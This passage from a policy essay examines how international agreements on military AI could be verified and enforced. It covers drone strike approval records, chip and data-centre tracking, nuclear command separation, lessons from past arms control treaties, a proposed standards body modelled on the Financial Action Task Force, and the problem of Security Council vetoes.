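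A record of approval would show how long the operator looked at the image, though it wouldn't prove that they understood the target. An army whose officers approved each strike within 20 seconds would therefore have to hand over evidence of this. The same technique could presumably record approvals in targeting software such as Maven, although Altmann designed it for uncrewed weapons. Armies already record most remote-controlled attacks, so he expects the extra cost to be negligible. Even without a treaty, an army accused of an unlawful strike could use such records to defend itself, if a trusted intermediary held the codes.

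Outsiders can also gather evidence without the army's help. Kallenborn suggests looking for drones that react faster than a person could, or for swarms too large for their operators to direct. Investigators can examine crashed drones. If a drone has no way of receiving commands, it probably attacked by itself.

Each clue can be misleading or hidden. A large group of drones may be following routes that someone programmed in advance, and a military drone may encrypt or destroy its data. The Harpy has selected its own radar targets since the 1990s without a specialised AI chip, although Kallenborn treats the absence of such a chip as strong evidence that a drone was not autonomous. In 2021 a UN report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used it that way, while acknowledging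 that Turkish systems were capable of it. Nobody has yet settled the question publicly.

Agreed test procedures could show how well a system performs, not just who approved an attack. But an army could test one version and fight with another. To help detect this, each attack record could include a hash of the software the weapon was running, which inspectors could compare with the hash of the version that passed.

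### Counting chips and finding data centres

Most recent research on verification concerns frontier models, which require thousands of specialised chips. Governments could track new chips from the factory to the data centre fairly reliably, because chips are physical objects and few companies can make the most advanced ones. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines needed to print the circuits.

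Finding existing chips is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten measure a site's size in H100s, AI chips that Nvidia introduced in 2022.

| Size of site | Power use | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | About 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment that is unusually large for the building |
| 1,000 H100s | About 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
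| 100 H100s | About 0.1 megawatts | Almost nothing; the site fits in a 12-metre container |

A program that searches satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. Even large sites might go undetected if a government hid them, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Researchers could probably trace many of the rest, but about a million might still be unaccounted for.

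Inspectors who find a site also need to know what its chips are doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check:

- security features inside the chips that log what they do;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure power use, to reveal work that nobody declared;
- protection and rewards for whistleblowers;
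- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence work.

The approaches that depend on people could start soon, but a determined state could probably evade the technical ones until engineers have developed them much further. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a design that would record the traffic on the line connecting a whole data centre to the outside world, so that inspectors would not have to trust the other side's chips. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that states can limit frontier AI in ways that others can verify and audit.

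That may be right about frontier AI, but it would leave out much of military AI. These methods could show that a country had trained a very large model, but not that its army had used the model to choose targets. They would also miss a drone that runs a small program on a cheap chip. Fujimoto and Benz suspect that the amount of computing predicts danger better for military systems than for AI in general, and want researchers to test this. The idea is plausible for software that plans whole campaigns, but implausible for a weapon that recognises one type of radar.

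### Checking that nuclear launch systems are separate

Physical separation between an AI and a launch mechanism is easier to check in principle than software, because inspectors could look for a cable, a radio link or a shared computer. If there is no connection, the AI's software hardly matters. *AI Verification*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, deals with how to establish whether a military machine contains an AI and which functions that AI could command.

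But no nuclear power will let a rival trace the wiring of its command system, because the rival could use that knowledge to attack it. A country's own security-cleared experts could inspect the system instead, though rivals might not believe them. Inspectors would also have to return after each upgrade, and they still couldn't tell whether AI had helped produce the warning that reached the president.

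Armies may be moving away from keeping AI separate from nuclear command. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for linking its forces through shared data, much of it processed by AI, includes integrating nuclear command and communications. This creates more connections to check, though it does not mean that AI can launch weapons.

### What older treaties managed to check

Arms control often works with little or no verification. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade.

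Nuclear safeguards are the most thorough precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps accounts of declared nuclear material, visits sites, runs cameras, takes environmental samples and studies satellite images, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) summarises. The system works because uranium and plutonium are scarce and hard to make, and they leave traces. But it has sometimes failed. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site the agency visited regularly. Governments responded by giving the agency wider access in countries that agreed to it.

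The Non-Proliferation Treaty also gave countries access to civilian nuclear technology in return for giving up nuclear weapons. *IAEA Solution* (2022) considers a similar bargain for AI, which might appeal to India and other countries that complain about being denied technology.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concludes that states could manage the foreseeable problems of verifying large-scale AI development, as they did with nuclear arms, but only if they prepare. To prepare, they would need to develop inspection methods that protect secrets and set up an initial, incomplete system that they could extend quickly once they had the political will. The nuclear comparison applies well to data centres but much less to drones.

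The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer parallel, because chemicals, like software, have many civilian uses. Its inspectors watched members destroy every declared stockpile, finishing in 2023, and they regularly visit ordinary chemical plants. Any member can also demand a short-notice inspection of another, though none did in the treaty's first 25 years. The most relevant part for military AI is the investigation of alleged attacks, in which experts examine samples, wreckage and witnesses' accounts. They can establish that someone used a banned weapon even if inspectors never saw it in storage. Altmann's records would give investigators of a drone strike similar evidence.

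The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a vast secret weapons programme, which Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Negotiators spent years on a system of checks, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. Fujimoto and Benz blame the failure on the number of governments and companies involved, the worldwide spread of research skills, and the overlap between civilian and military work. They expect military AI to be even harder, because software is intangible and changes quickly.

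If governments try to limit which autonomous weapons armies possess, the result will most likely resemble the biological weapons treaty, which has no inspections. They would do better to limit how armies use these weapons, since investigators have had some success in examining the use of chemical weapons. A treaty without inspections could still be useful. Wan and colleagues count 111 signatories to the convention on cluster munitions, and they think it has damaged the reputations of countries that use them. But a damaged reputation matters little to a government at war.

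### Trager's standards body

Trager (2026) proposes to avoid the problem of inspections by checking governments' rules instead of their computers. An international body would set safety standards for AI, certify the countries that wrote them into law and name those that did not. Members would trade AI technology only with certified countries. The Netherlands could withhold chip-making machines from an uncertified country, and South Korea could withhold memory chips.

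The main model is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries created in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It judges whether each country's laws and regulators deal properly with money laundering, without inspecting banks itself, and puts countries that fall short on a grey list or a black list. Banks then avoid the listed countries for fear of fines and losing access to dollars. Membership has grown from 16 to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards.

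Trager's standards might ban models that pose serious biological risks, require outside evaluation, and allow AI to develop its own successors only under strict supervision. Anyone could read a country's laws to see whether it had adopted the standards. The body could check whether companies complied by using data from the firms that rent out computing power and information that developers agreed to share. Trager thinks that governments could set up the body within months, and that the United States and China would probably join if their trading partners did.

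In the game, the proposal uses trade to raise *c*, and it makes *q* high for laws because they are public. It is much weaker on what happens inside an army. A government could pass a good law on human approval of strikes and secretly ignore it, and the firms that rent out computing power would have no data on a drone unit. The body could reach armies indirectly if its standards required companies to record how military customers used their models, but defence ministries would resist this.

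Large countries are also harder to blacklist than small ones. The Financial Action Task Force suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not put the country on its black list, despite repeated requests from Ukraine. A body that tried to list the United States would be threatening the country that has most of the world's AI computing capacity. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal with China on the pace of AI development, but that China will not agree to remain permanently in second place. Penalties can help enforce a fair agreement but probably can't make a rival accept an unfair one.

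### When the violator holds a veto

A permanent member of the Security Council can end an investigation into violations by vetoing its renewal, as Russia did over chemical weapons in Syria. In 2015 the Council set up a joint investigation with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks there, and it extended the investigation in 2016. In October 2017 the investigators blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. In October and November 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed three drafts that would have extended the investigation again, and it ended that November.

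The organisation's members, none of which has a veto there, then acted without the Council. In 2018 they voted to let the organisation's own staff identify those responsible, and in 2021 they suspended some of Syria's membership rights, including its vote.

The Council is in an even weaker position when the accused is a permanent member, because that member can veto sanctions or the use of force against it. In 1986 the United States vetoed a draft resolution calling on it to comply with the International Court of Justice's judgment on its actions in Nicaragua. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement. In theory, this could allow an investigation of a permanent member's drone strike. But members have seldom insisted on this rule, and the accused state would dispute that it applied.

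A majority of the Council can still hold a public meeting and hear from investigators, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. It can also call an emergency session of the General Assembly, as it did after Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. At that session, 141 states condemned the invasion. Many governments also imposed their own sanctions, which were costly for Russia but did not end the war. Even a large penalty may therefore fail against a government that thinks it is fighting for something vital.

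A treaty on military AI would therefore need enforcement powers of its own. The treaty could let its organisation demand the records of a disputed attack and count a refusal as a violation. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, other states can presume that a state refusing to cooperate has something to hide. A permanent member that had joined the treaty could still refuse, but only openly. The other members could then exclude it from shared testing, training and exports without asking the Council.
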